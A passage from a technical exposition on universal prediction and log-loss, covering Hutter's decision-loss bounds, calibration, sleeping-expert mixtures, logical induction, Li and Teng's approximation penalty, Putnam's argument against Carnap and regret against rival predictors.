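and solving for the difference gives

$$E^\rho-E^\mu \le D_n+\sqrt{4E^\mu D_n+D_n^2}.$$

This is slightly sharper than the bound above and allows about 1,730 extra errors in the example instead of 1,800.

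The longer proof for general losses shows that at every step, for any $A>0$, the learner's expected loss is at most $(1+A)$ times the informed loss plus $(2+1/A)$ times the relative entropy. Summing this bound over all steps and choosing the best $A$ gives the result.

For counting errors, the total squared error of the forecasts, summed over all symbols of the alphabet, could replace $D_n$ in the bound. Hutter's one-step example shows that this doesn't work for general losses, and it extends to a whole sequence. In the extended example, the source always produces ones, and the predictor is the one from the discussion of Vovk's theorem, which assigns probability $1/t$ to a zero at step $t$, starting at $t=2$. At each step, a zero would cause a loss of 1, and insurance against it costs $0.9/t$. The decision maker always buys the insurance and has spent about 12 after a million steps, although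 a zero can't occur. The total squared error, summed over both symbols, stays below 1.3, so the bound would allow an extra loss of at most 2.6. The excess log-loss is 13.8 nats, so the bound with $D_n$ does allow a loss of 12.

### When the bound is tight

Suppose two people know that a coin is fair, and one always guesses heads while the other always guesses tails. Exactly one of them is right on each toss, so the gap between their error counts follows a random walk, and its expected size after 10,000 tosses is about 80. Both have zero excess log-loss and the same expected number of errors, so this gap doesn't test a bound on expected loss. But it shows that luck alone can produce differences of order $\sqrt n$ on a single run.

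To show that the bound is tight, Hutter uses coins that are nearly fair. At each toss, the probability of heads is either 0.55 or 0.45, according to a hidden list of $n$ bits. If all $2^n$ lists have equal weight, earlier tosses give no information about the next one, and the mixture always assigns heads a probability of 1/2. If the learner always breaks these ties in the wrong direction, it makes 5,500 errors on average over 10,000 tosses, while the informed guesser makes 4,500. The learner's excess log-loss is about 50 nats, which gives a limit of 1,001 extra errors under the sharper bound, just above the 1,000 it makes on average.

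A learner who breaks ties differently can do better on that particular list, but no learner can do well on all the lists. Every guessing strategy averages 5,000 errors over the lists, so on some list it makes at least 500 more errors than the informed guesser. That is half the excess the bound allows, and Hutter left open whether the gap could be closed.

These examples rely on true probabilities near 1/2, where a small error can reverse the guess. Suppose that on a binary sequence the true probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least $\varepsilon$. If the learner's guess is the wrong one and the true probability differs from 1/2 by $\delta$, the learner's chance of error is higher by $2\delta$, while the relative entropy is at least $2\delta^2$. The extra errors per nat are therefore at most $1/\delta$, and

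$$E^\rho-E^\mu \le \frac{D_n}{\varepsilon}.$$

Hutter gives a similar bound with $\varepsilon^2$ in place of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and an excess of at most 69 nats, the learner makes at most 690 extra errors on the infinite sequence, compared with 6,900 under Hutter's bound. When Laplace's rule predicts the coin that lands heads two times in three, its excess after 1,000 tosses is 2.8 nats, so it makes at most 17 extra errors, compared with 67 under the square-root bound.

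The square root also disappears if the best action changes smoothly with the forecast, because a small error in the forecast then changes the action slightly instead of reversing it. For example, if the action is to state a probability and the loss is the squared error, the total extra loss is at most $D_n/2$.

### Good guesses from bad probabilities

Small excess log-loss is sufficient but not necessary for good decisions. Suppose a coin lands heads one time in three, and a forecaster always gives heads a probability of 1/4. Both the forecaster and someone who knows the bias will guess tails every time, so the forecaster makes no extra errors. But the forecaster's excess log-loss averages 0.017 nats per toss, or about 17,400 nats over a million tosses. This grows linearly, so the forecaster fails the sublinear criterion.

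The criterion is stricter than necessary for someone who just has to guess the next toss. They only need to know whether the probability of heads is above or below 1/2, so a more precise estimate of the bias doesn't help them.

The usual reply is that forecasters often don't know what their forecasts will be used for. Suppose someone offers the same forecaster a ticket that costs 30p and pays £1 if the coin lands heads. The ticket is worth about 33p on average, but the forecaster values it at 25p and declines. If the offer is repeated at every toss, the forecaster misses about £33,000 of expected profit over a million tosses. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) interprets the threshold weights in Schervish's theorem as how much each possible decision matters to someone who doesn't yet know which one they will face. Painsky and Wornell recommend log-loss for the same reason, but acknowledge that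 it may converge more slowly than the other measures it bounds.

This reply is weaker when a predictor can't get close to the truth. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) trained linear models on synthetic data with different losses and compared how much worse their decisions were in the least favourable of several settings. Log-loss did best on average when the model could represent the true probabilities. When it couldn't, a loss designed for the uncertain thresholds led to better decisions but worse log-loss. The experiment used only two data-generating processes, but the result makes sense because a model that can't avoid errors should make them where they affect decisions least, and minimising log-loss may not produce that pattern of errors.

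Even when the truth is within reach, the argument from unknown decisions doesn't by itself justify log-loss. Serving every bounded decision requires only that the average absolute error go to zero, which is weaker than sublinear excess log-loss. For example, anyone who acts on the forecasts of the earlier predictor that gave the right symbol a probability of $e^{-t}$ at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses at most 1 extra at each of those rare steps, yet the predictor's excess log-loss grows linearly. We need another reason to use log-loss, such as the possibility of very large losses, or the fact that averaging with other predictors preserves sublinear excess log-loss but can ruin a small absolute error.

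*U-Calibration* (2023) looks directly for forecasts that serve unknown decision makers, giving every decision maker with bounded losses sublinear regret compared with the best fixed action. Calibrated forecasts, in which events given probability $p$ happen about a fraction $p$ of the time, are sufficient for this but not necessary. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) notes that a user might get a better guarantee from a learning algorithm designed for their own loss than from shared forecasts.

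### Repeated betting

Hutter also applies the bound to games of chance, in which a player bets at every round and wants to know how long it takes to come out ahead. Suppose a player who knows the source has an average expected profit of $\bar p>0$ per round, the most anyone can win in a round is $p_{\max}$, and the best and worst results differ by $p_\Delta$. Hutter shows that the learner's total expected profit is positive once

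$$n > \frac{2p_\Delta(2p_{\max}-\bar p)}{\bar p^{\,2}}\,D_n.$$

The waiting time is proportional to the relative entropy, and when the average profit $\bar p$ is small, halving it makes the wait about four times as long. Hutter compares this to detecting a weak signal in noise, where halving the signal quadruples the number of measurements needed, but admits that treating the average profit as the signal is the weakest part of the comparison.

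In Hutter's example, a dealer has two dice, one with two black faces and four white, the other with four black and two white. The dealer chooses between them by a fixed rule, such as using the first die whenever the corresponding digit of π is 7. A bet on the colour costs \$3 and returns \$5 if right. A player who knows the rule wins two bets in three and makes 33 cents per round on average. The formula gives a waiting time of $330\,D_n$ rounds, or about 23,000 for a source with a 100-bit description.

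We can shorten this with the bound for probabilities away from 1/2. Here $\varepsilon$ is 1/6, so the learner makes at most $6D_n$ extra wrong bets, each costing \$5. The player's expected profit is therefore at least $n/3-30D_n$ dollars, which is positive after $90\,D_n$ rounds, or about 6,200. Both figures are upper limits, so the player may start to profit much sooner.

### Unbounded losses and actions with consequences

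The stakes in the dice game are fixed. If stakes can grow without limit, even a predictor with very small excess log-loss can lead to ruinous decisions. For example, a decision maker might use Laplace's rule on the coin that always lands heads, when tails on toss $t$ would cost £$t^2$ and insurance against it costs £$t/2$. Laplace's rule gives tails a probability of $1/(t+1)$, so the insurance always looks worth buying. After 1,000 tosses, the decision maker has spent £250,250 on it, although the excess log-loss is only 6.9 nats. Log-loss is itself unbounded, but Hutter notes that the theorem isn't needed there, because the extra loss is exactly $D_n$.

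The bound also assumes a probabilistic source, because it limits expected loss. *A Universal Probability Assignment for Prediction of Individual Sequences* (2013) shows that no deterministic probability assignment can give such a guarantee for every individual sequence and every loss, if the losses include counting errors.

Finally, the bound assumes that actions don't affect what happens next. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but a lender who refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Suppose 95% of applicants would repay, but the predictor gives repayment a probability of only 1/2, so the lender refuses everyone. The predictor correctly forecasts that no repayments will arrive, so its excess log-loss is zero, while the lender misses a profit on nearly every application. Minimizing immediate expected loss is also no longer the right rule, because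 a few risky loans would reveal how often people repay. In 2001, Hutter wrote that loss bounds for agents that influence their surroundings had yet to be proved.

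## Failures the criterion does not detect

The sublinear criterion and the guarantees for decisions are both averages over all steps. A predictor can therefore meet the criterion while giving bad forecasts at every step that matters, if those steps are rare enough.

### Rare steps that matter

Suppose a river floods only on days whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). A predictor assigns probability $1/(t+1)$ to a flood on day $t$. The same rule worked well for rare zeros in the argument against a logarithmic threshold, and it meets the criterion here too. After a million days its excess loss is about 11,838 nats, or 0.012 per day, and the average goes to zero. But the predictor gives each flood a lower probability than the one before, and by the thousandth flood, on day 1,000,000, that probability is about one in a million.

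Opening the gates of a dam for a day costs £1,000, and a flood does £1 million of damage if the gates are shut. Opening them is therefore worthwhile when the probability of a flood exceeds 1/1,000. From day 1,000 onwards, the predictor's probability is always lower than that, so a keeper who relies on it never opens the gates again. By day 1,000,000, another 969 floods have done £969 million of damage. A keeper who knew the dates would have prevented this damage for £969,000. Averaged over a million days, the difference is less than £1,000 a day, and this average keeps falling as floods become rarer, so the earlier bound on decisions holds without helping the keeper.

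To detect this failure, we can divide by the number of important steps instead of the number of all steps. Let $m_n$ be the number of important steps among the first $n$. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality bounds the average extra loss per important step by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D_n}{m_n}}.$$

So it is enough for $D_n$ to grow more slowly than $m_n$. For the floods, $m_n$ is about $\sqrt n$. After a million days, the predictor's excess is 11.8 nats per flood, and it is still rising.

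If we don't know which steps will matter, we can require the average excess to vanish on every infinite set of steps chosen in advance. This is equivalent to requiring the expected relative entropy at step $t$ to go to zero, because if it kept returning above some positive level, the average excess would not vanish on the steps where it did. Laplace's rule meets this requirement for every coin, even though its cumulative excess is unbounded. The earlier predictor that predicts badly at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on does not meet it.

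### The unit of time

Suppose a coin lands heads two times in three, and a forecaster always gives heads probability 1/2. The forecaster's expected excess log-loss is 0.057 nats per toss, so the total grows linearly. Now suppose zeros are inserted between the tosses, with one after the first toss, two after the second, and so on. The forecaster knows this pattern and predicts the zeros with certainty, but still gives heads probability 1/2 at every toss. The total excess now grows only as the square root of the sequence's length, so the forecaster meets the criterion without ever learning the coin's bias.

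The first million symbols contain 1,413 tosses, so the excess is 80 nats, or 0.00008 per symbol, and it grows like $\sqrt n$. The forecaster now passes, although its forecasts for the tosses are the same. This works only if the runs of zeros keep getting longer. With nine zeros after every toss, the excess would still grow linearly, at a tenth of the original rate.

The verdict can also change in the other direction. Laplace's rule has an excess of $\ln(n+1)$ on the always-heads coin, which is sublinear. Suppose we toss the coin once on the first day, twice on the second, four times on the third, and keep doubling. After $K$ days there have been $2^K-1$ tosses, so the excess is exactly $K\ln 2$. Per toss the average goes to zero, but per day it stays at 0.69 nats for ever. (If we treat a day's results as one symbol, the alphabet grows, but the chain rule still applies.)

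Padding and regrouping change only the divisor, not the total excess. One remedy is to decide which events count and divide by their number, but this requires a judgement that the criterion was meant to make unnecessary. Another is to divide the excess by the source's own expected loss. For the always-1/2 forecaster, this ratio is 0.089 with or without the zeros. But a deterministic source has an expected loss of zero, so even Laplace's rule would fail on the always-heads coin.

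Bounded excess avoids both problems because it doesn't involve a divisor. If the total never exceeds $B$, then the excess on any set of steps, however sparse, is at most $B$, and the average over the first $m$ of them is at most $B/m$. Regrouping the symbols or adding perfectly predicted ones leaves $B$ unchanged. If the predictor has to learn the pattern of added symbols, $B$ rises by a fixed amount, which for the universal mixture $M$ is at most about the length of the pattern's description.

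For example, if a mixture includes the flood schedule with weight $2^{-20}$, its total loss on that schedule is at most 13.9 nats. Each flood with a forecast probability below 1/1,000 adds more than 6.9 nats of loss, so the gates can be shut for at most two floods.

Bounded excess log-loss is a demanding standard that no predictor meets for every coin bias, but it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions by any particular time. For a source with a 100-bit description, the bound allows 69 nats of excess, which is enough for the predictor to give the right symbol a probability of only 1/4 at each of the first 50 steps that matter.

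### Calibration

The criterion compares forecasts with true probabilities that nobody can see. Calibration compares them with how often the events actually happen.

A calibrated forecaster can fail the sublinear criterion. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., a forecaster who always says 1/2 is calibrated, because half the symbols are ones. But the sequence is deterministic, so the forecaster's excess loss is $\ln 2$ per step. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a reasoner whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can cheat and appear calibrated by also assigning 80% to things they are sure of. Under log-loss, each of these insincere forecasts adds 0.22 nats.

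The flood predictor, on the other hand, meets the sublinear criterion and is also calibrated overall, since its forecasts and the frequency of floods both go to zero. Its error appears only when we look at the square-numbered days separately. On the first thousand of them, its average forecast is 0.001, but a flood occurs every time.

We can test forecasts on part of a sequence with a selection rule, which uses the past symbols and forecasts to decide, before each step, whether to include that step. We then compare the average forecast on the included steps with the frequency of ones on those steps. For example, suppose a forecaster always gives a one probability 1/2 on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, .... If the rule includes only the odd-numbered steps, the average forecast is 1/2 but the frequency of ones is 0.

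Sublinear excess does guarantee calibration under any rule that includes a positive fraction of the steps. Suppose a rule includes at least $\delta n$ of the first $n$ symbols of a binary sequence. The expected gap between average forecast and frequency on those steps is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{D_n}{2\delta n}} + \frac{1}{2\delta\sqrt n}.$$

The first term comes from Pinsker's inequality and bounds the distance between forecasts and true probabilities. The second bounds the distance between true probabilities and outcomes, which is due to chance. If $D_n$ is sublinear, both terms go to zero. After a million steps with an average excess of 0.001 nats, the bound is 0.076 for a rule that includes a tenth of the steps. If the rule includes a vanishing fraction of the steps, $\delta$ shrinks with $n$, and the bound may become uninformative.

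Bounded excess loss from dominance gives a much stronger result, which follows from a theorem of Dawid. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves that a coherent Bayesian, whose forecasts all come from a single distribution $\rho$ over sequences, expects to be well calibrated. If the sequence came from $\rho$, the difference between each symbol and its forecast would have mean zero. By a law of large numbers, the average difference would then almost surely go to zero over the steps chosen by any selection rule that includes infinitely many of them.

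On its own, the theorem is no reason to trust the forecaster. It also applies to a forecaster who always says 1/2 and so gives the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... probability zero. Dawid considers its implications for the theory of coherence "destructive". But if the source is absolutely continuous with respect to $\rho$, miscalibration has probability zero under the source as well as under $\rho$. So any mixture that includes the source is almost surely calibrated under every selection rule that selects infinitely many steps, however sparse they are.

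Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging*, prove an equivalence between notions of merging and notions of calibration. One direction is easy to see if selection rules can use knowledge of the source. If the forecasts don't converge at every step, a rule can select only the steps at which the forecast is too high by some fixed amount, or only those at which it is too low, and the predictor is miscalibrated on those steps. Calibration under all such rules therefore requires convergence at every step, which no predictor achieves for every stationary source.

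No predictor is calibrated on every sequence if no source is assumed. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proves a result of this kind about Dawid's framework. A predictor already fails on the earlier sequence, in which every symbol is the one it considers less likely (0 if tied). One rule selects the steps with forecasts below 1/2, where every symbol is a 1, and another selects the rest, where every symbol is a 0. At least one of these rules selects infinitely many steps, and the gap on those steps is at least 1/2.

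### Separate accounts for subsequences

We can list the subsequences we care about and track log-loss separately on each, instead of requiring calibration under all rules. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) gives a method for doing this by combining forecasters that may abstain, known as specialists or sleeping experts. A specialist is awake at the steps where it forecasts and asleep at the others.

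The learner forecasts with a weighted average of the specialists who are awake. After seeing the symbol, it updates their weights by Bayes' rule, keeping their combined weight the same. The weights of sleeping specialists don't change. With $N$ specialists and equal initial weights, this gives

$$\sum_{\substack{t\le n\\ i\text{ awake}}} \text{learner's log-loss} \;\le\; \sum_{\substack{t\le n\\ i\text{ awake}}} \text{specialist } i\text{'s log-loss} \;+\; \ln N$$

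for every specialist $i$, every $n$ and every sequence. The condition is that at least one specialist is awake at each step. Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, prove the same bound for every mixable loss, with $(\ln N)/\eta$ in place of $\ln N$, where $\eta$ is the number in the definition of mixability.

The proof for log-loss treats a sleeping specialist as making the same forecast as the learner. The average over all $N$ specialists then equals the average over those that are awake, so the learner's forecast is that of an ordinary Bayesian mixture. Its total loss therefore exceeds that of any specialist, with the missing forecasts filled in this way, by at most $\ln N$. The learner and specialist $i$ have equal losses while the specialist sleeps, so the same bound holds over only the steps at which it is awake.

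We can repair the flood predictor by combining it with a specialist that makes predictions only on square-numbered days and always predicts a flood. The combined predictor's total loss on all flood days is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the original predictor lost about 11,800 nats on the first thousand alone. Its loss on the whole sequence exceeds the original's by at most 0.69 nats. Adding predictable days to the sequence doesn't change the bound on flood-day loss.

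The method also helps with the sequences from Leike in which only every second symbol is predictable. A specialist can predict those symbols and abstain on the rest. With $N$ specialists, the learner then loses at most $\ln N$ in total on the predictable symbols. In an ordinary mixture, each candidate has to forecast every symbol, including those it has no useful information about.

Freund and colleagues had text classification in mind, with each specialist active only when a particular word appears in an article. With $10^5$ words, the total extra loss for each word is at most 11.5 nats. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) applies the method to weather forecasting and gives a regret bound that depends on how the experts are activated.

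Someone has to list the subsequences beforehand and supply a specialist that predicts well on each one, because the learner is only guaranteed to do almost as well as that specialist. The additional $\ln N$ in the bound is also large for a short subsequence. With a million specialists it is 13.8 nats, or 0.46 nats per step if the subsequence has 30 important steps. An infinite list needs unequal weights, and the additional term for a specialist with weight $w_i$ is then $\ln(1/w_i)$ instead of $\ln N$.

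The work that led to logical induction used the same device, with programs as specialists. A program could abstain on a bit, and the algorithm then assigned that program the algorithm's own forecast. As a result, the algorithm did nearly as well as each sufficiently fast program on the bits that program predicted.

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret each probability as the price of a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true. Under their criterion, no polynomial-time trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits at these prices. A trader can choose to trade only on one subsequence of statements, so the prices there must also rule out unlimited profits.

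In this setting, answers may arrive long after the forecasts, which makes calibration harder. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that a coherent forecaster who always knows the earlier outcomes expects to be calibrated. Without this feedback, the result can fail. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on one coin toss that the forecaster hasn't seen. The right probability for each answer is 1/2, but the frequency of correct answers will be 0 or 1.

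Garrabrant and colleagues use a mathematical version of this example. Statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and those in the same cluster are all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is too far out to compute in time. Each cluster contains about 90% of the statements so far, so the frequency of true statements is at least 90% after a true cluster and at most 10% after a false one. A reasoner who assigns probability 1/2 to every statement is doing as well as possible, but looks calibrated only when the frequency passes through 50%.

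Their theorem on unbiasedness from feedback gives a condition that rules out such cases. Let a polynomial-time program list statements that the axioms can each prove or disprove. Write $P_i$ for the price of statement $i$ on day $i$, and let $T_i$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A selection rule gives each statement a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1, which a polynomial-time program derives continuously from the prices so far. The weights must add up to infinity. Then

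$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} v_i\,(P_i-T_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} v_i} \;\to\; 0$$

if there is a strictly increasing function $f$ such that:

- $f(k)>k$ for every $k$, and a program can compute $f(k)$ in time polynomial in $f(k)$;
- the weights are zero except at statements $f(1), f(2), f(3)$ and so on;
- a program can settle statement $f(k)$ in time $O(f(k+1))$.

In other words, the selected statements are far enough apart that the truth of each is known before the next is assigned a probability. Without the condition on $f$, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the average bias comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

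Convergence can be extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge "poor convergence bounds" and call their algorithm impractical. No program can compute, for an arbitrary statement, how long its price takes to get close to its final value, because such a program could be used to separate the provable statements of arithmetic from the disprovable ones, which no program can do.

### Predictors that only approximate a mixture

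Errors can be rare in probability as well as in time. A predictor may approximate a Bayesian mixture $\xi$ very closely on the sequences that $\xi$ is likely to produce, but differ greatly from $\xi$ on one unlikely sequence. If the true source produces that sequence, the errors are certain to occur.

Li and Teng measure the quality of the approximation by the predictor's excess log-loss when sequences come from the mixture itself. Suppose this excess is at most $\eta$ bits, however long the sequence. They prove that on a source with weight $w$, the excess is at most

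$$\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)\text{ bits}.$$

The first term is the mixture's bound multiplied by about 1.58, and the second is the penalty for approximation. The division by $w$ comes from dominance, under which an error that averages $\eta$ under the mixture can average about $\eta/w$ under the source.

Li and Teng show that a penalty of this size can occur by using a prefix that the mixture rarely produces. A mixture can contain $2^{30}$ sequences, one for each string of 30 bits followed by zeros forever, with equal weights of $w=2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. The exact mixture loses 30 bits on the first 30 symbols of any of these sequences. It has then identified the sequence and loses nothing more.

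Now choose one of the 30-bit strings and change the predictor only after that string. For the next 1,073,741 symbols it gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, and then it goes back to predicting zeros with certainty. When sequences come from the mixture, the chosen string appears with probability $2^{-30}$, so the expected cost of the change is

$$1{,}073{,}741\times 2^{-30}\approx 0.001\text{ bits}.$$

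But when the true source is the sequence that starts with this string, the predictor always reaches the bad forecasts, and each one adds a full bit of loss. Its excess is 1,073,771 bits instead of 30. For more than a million symbols, it does no better than guessing by coin toss. After that it makes no more errors, so it satisfies both the sublinear criterion and the stricter requirement of bounded excess.

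With $\eta=0.001$ bits, the penalty term grows quickly as the weight falls:

| Weight of the source | Exact mixture's bound (bits) | Penalty term $\eta/w$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 10 | 1 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 20 | 1,049 |
| $2^{-30}$ | 30 | 1,073,742 |
| $2^{-40}$ | 40 | about 1.1 billion |

For a mixture with the universal weights, the penalty can be of order $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, and Li and Teng prove that infinitely many computable sources reach this order. The approximate predictor can therefore lose something like $10^{27}$ bits on a source with a 100-bit description, where the exact mixture loses at most about 100 bits more than the source.

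The penalty is tiny when averaged over sources by weight. The identity behind Pareto optimality shows that the average difference between the two predictors' excess losses equals the approximate predictor's excess loss under the mixture, which is at most $\eta$. In the example, one source in $2^{30}$ has an extra loss of about a million bits and the others have none, so the average is 0.001 bits. An evaluation that samples sources by weight would almost certainly miss the problem.

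Li and Teng apply this to language models. In their idealised picture, each training text comes from a task drawn at random, and the predictor with the lowest expected log-loss is the mixture over tasks, which a real model only approximates. They suggest this helps explain why models can do well on average across benchmarks but poorly on rare tasks. It is also a reason to add training data for tasks that are rare but important. If such a task makes up 1% of the training distribution instead of one part in $2^{30}$, the bound falls from 1.7 million bits to about 11, provided training still gets within 0.001 bits of the new mixture.

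The theorem shows that a predictor can have a small average error and still fail badly, but not that trained models do. The predictor in the example errs only after one exact string, and there is no particular reason to expect training to distribute errors that way. The example's $\eta$ is also unrealistically small for a total over the whole sequence. A model with an average excess of 0.001 bits per symbol has an $\eta$ of 10 bits on texts of 10,000 symbols. At that value, the theorem's guarantee is too weak to be much use for rare tasks.

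One remedy Li and Teng consider is again to measure the predictor's excess separately, this time for each category of tasks. If the excess is at most $\eta_j$ under the mixture of tasks in category $j$, the average penalty within that category is at most $\eta_j$, however rare the category is. The predictor needs category labels only during training. It can still do badly on a rare task within a large category.

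The other remedy needs no labels. Training minimises the expected square of the total log-loss, which punishes a very large loss on a rare sequence much more heavily. If training gets within $\eta$ of the minimum, the excess on a binary source of weight $w$ is at most

$$\log_2\frac1w+\log_2(2n)+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{w}}\text{ bits}.$$

With $w=2^{-30}$, $\eta=0.001$ and a million symbols, this is about 1,090 bits instead of more than a million. The two values of $\eta$ aren't directly comparable, because this one is in squared bits and is harder to achieve. For example, if the total loss on a text is 1,000 bits, one more bit raises its square by 2,001. The mixture is also no longer the best predictor for the squared objective, which is where the term $\log_2(2n)$ comes from. This bound on the excess grows logarithmically with sequence length, so the remedy gives up guaranteed bounded excess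 in return for a much smaller penalty on rare sources.

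## Success when no true distribution is assumed

The results so far compare a predictor with a source's true probabilities, and most also assume that the source belongs to a known class. A forecaster may have no grounds for either assumption. Suppose a forecaster gave probability 1/2 to each outcome in a string of 1,000 heads and tails. If the string came from a fair coin, the forecaster's excess log-loss is zero. If it came from a machine that was certain to print this string, the excess is 693 nats. We can't tell from the string which figure is correct. There may be no correct figure, because the data may not have come from a probabilistic source at all, a case that Merhav and Feder allow for.

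### Reliability and optimality

Sterkenburg distinguishes two aims for a universal predictor. It can be reliable, meaning that it converges to the truth, whatever the truth is, or optimal, meaning that it does nearly as well as any rival method on any sequence. Reliability depends on what the world might be like, while optimality depends on which other methods are available.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction with something like an optimality argument: we can't show that induction will succeed, but perhaps we can show that it succeeds if any method does. He proposed the "straight rule", which predicts that the frequency observed so far will continue. Its forecasts converge to the limiting frequency whenever one exists. But on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... they approach 1/2, while a rival method that predicts the alternation incurs no loss. Sterkenburg thinks that Reichenbach's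 strategy for defending induction is more promising with log-loss and a larger set of rivals.

### No predictor is reliable on every sequence

Every predictor, including the universal mixture $M$, has an excess of at least $n\ln 2$ on the binary sequence that always continues with the symbol to which the predictor assigns lower probability. For $M$, this sequence can't be computable, because $M$'s total loss on any computable sequence is bounded.

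Such failures extend beyond one specially built sequence. A predictor's probabilities for the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ add up to at most 1, so at most a fraction $e^{-k}$ of the strings can have a probability of $e^k2^{-n}$ or more. On these strings, the predictor beats a forecaster who always says 1/2 by at least $k$ nats. Over 1,000 symbols, a predictor can therefore save a tenth of that forecaster's loss, or 69 nats, on no more than about one string in $10^{30}$. Ryabko concludes that without any assumptions, the best one can do is give all outcomes equal probabilities.

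### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Solomonoff sought reliability only on computable sequences. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no usable method can achieve even this. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to turn induction into a branch of logic. Carnap's confirmation functions measure how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, for example, the probability that the next raven is black, given the ravens seen so far.

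Sterkenburg's 2018 thesis, *Universal Prediction: A Philosophical Investigation*, sets out the two conditions that Putnam thought an adequate function should meet. In terms of binary sequences, they are:

- If the sequence follows a computable rule, the probability that the next symbol will follow it too converges to 1.
- After any string, we can compute a number $s$ such that, if the next $s$ symbols are all ones, the function gives another one a probability above 1/2.

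The second condition asks only that we can work out how many ones would be enough to make the function expect another.

No function meets both. A program can compute $s$ for the empty string, write that many ones and then a zero, and repeat these steps on the string so far, forever. The resulting sequence is therefore computable. But at each zero, the function gave a one a probability above 1/2, so its probabilities for the right symbol don't converge to 1.

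Later authors often replace the second condition with the stronger requirement that the function be computable. Such a function fails on the computable sequence in which the next symbol is always the one it gives the lower probability.

The difference between the two versions matters for the sublinear criterion. Putnam's own conditions become compatible if we weaken the first to require only sublinear excess on every computable source. A predictor can then meet both by using $M$'s forecasts except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it always gives a one a probability of 0.6. Computing $s$ is easy for this predictor, because we only have to count the symbols before the next exceptional step. Each exception adds at most 0.92 nats to the excess, so the exceptions add at most about 17 nats in a million symbols. The other steps add no more than $M$'s bounded total. This predictor is still uncomputable,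 and no computable predictor has sublinear excess on every computable source.

$M$ meets Putnam's first condition. It escapes his argument only because no program can compute its forecasts, or even approximate them from below. A program can approximate $M$'s probability for any string from below. But if a program could also approximate $M$'s forecasts this way, it could try longer and longer runs of ones in parallel until one of the approximations exceeded 1/2. $M$ would then meet the second condition as well, which is impossible.

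Putnam thought scientists avoid the problem because they invent new hypotheses. In his model, they propose hypotheses one after another and predict with the first on the list that agrees with all the data. If the true hypothesis ever appears on the list, they eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that this comparison is unfair to Carnap. If a program produces the list, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and the same argument applies to it. If no program produces the list, the procedure isn't computable. A Bayesian mixture could draw its candidates from the same list and would be in the same position.

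Carnap gave up the first condition and kept the second. According to Sterkenburg, the argument implies that either science can't discover some computable patterns or science is itself an uncomputable process.

### Regret on a single sequence

Optimality doesn't require a true source. Let $\nu$ be a rival predictor. The regret of $\rho$ against $\nu$ on a string is the difference between their total log-losses,

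$$-\ln\rho(x_{1:n}) - \bigl[-\ln\nu(x_{1:n})\bigr] = \ln\frac{\nu(x_{1:n})}{\rho(x_{1:n})}.$$

This is the log-ratio in the definition of $D_n$, with a rival in place of the source and without the expectation. We can compute it from the data if we can compute both predictors.

The proof for mixtures carries over with the rival in place of the source, so a mixture that includes $\nu$ with weight $w$ has a regret of at most $\ln(1/w)$ on every sequence. For $M$ and any computable rival, this becomes

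$$-\ln M(x_{1:n}) \le -\ln\nu(x_{1:n}) + K(\nu)\ln 2 + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every rival and every sequence.

Suppose a weather service has a forecasting program whose shortest description is 10,000 bits long. If we ignore $c$, $M$'s total loss exceeds the program's by at most 6,931 nats, however the weather behaves. Over a million forecasts, that is about 0.007 nats per forecast. If the program averages 0.3 nats per forecast, $M$ averages at most 0.307.

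The earlier bound on the excess loss $D_n$ is a special case. If the data come from a computable source $\mu$, we can derive that bound by treating $\mu$ as the rival and averaging over its sequences.

Low regret doesn't guarantee that a predictor converges, even when a predictor it is compared with does. In the earlier example of averaging two predictors on a sequence of ones, one of them converged to the truth, but the average kept making bad forecasts at steps 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. Its regret against either predictor never exceeded $\ln 2$.

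### Competing with a fixed set of rivals

Regret is the central concept in prediction with expert advice, where a forecaster sees the forecasts of several experts before making one. Under log-loss, a mixture that gives $N$ experts equal initial weights has regret of at most $\ln N$, or 6.9 nats for a thousand experts.

Absolute loss doesn't allow such a small regret. Under this loss, a forecaster who assigns probability $q$ to a 1 loses $1-q$ if a 1 occurs and $q$ if a 0 occurs. Suppose one expert always forecasts 0, another always forecasts 1, and a fair coin generates the sequence. Whatever the forecaster predicts, their expected loss is 1/2 per toss. But one expert will usually be right more than half the time, and the better expert's average loss after $n$ tosses is about $n/2-0.4\sqrt n$. The forecaster's average regret against the better expert is therefore about $0.4\sqrt n$, or 40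 after 10,000 tosses, and on at least one sequence the regret must be at least as large as this average. Under log-loss, the forecaster can always keep regret against the same two experts to at most $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats.

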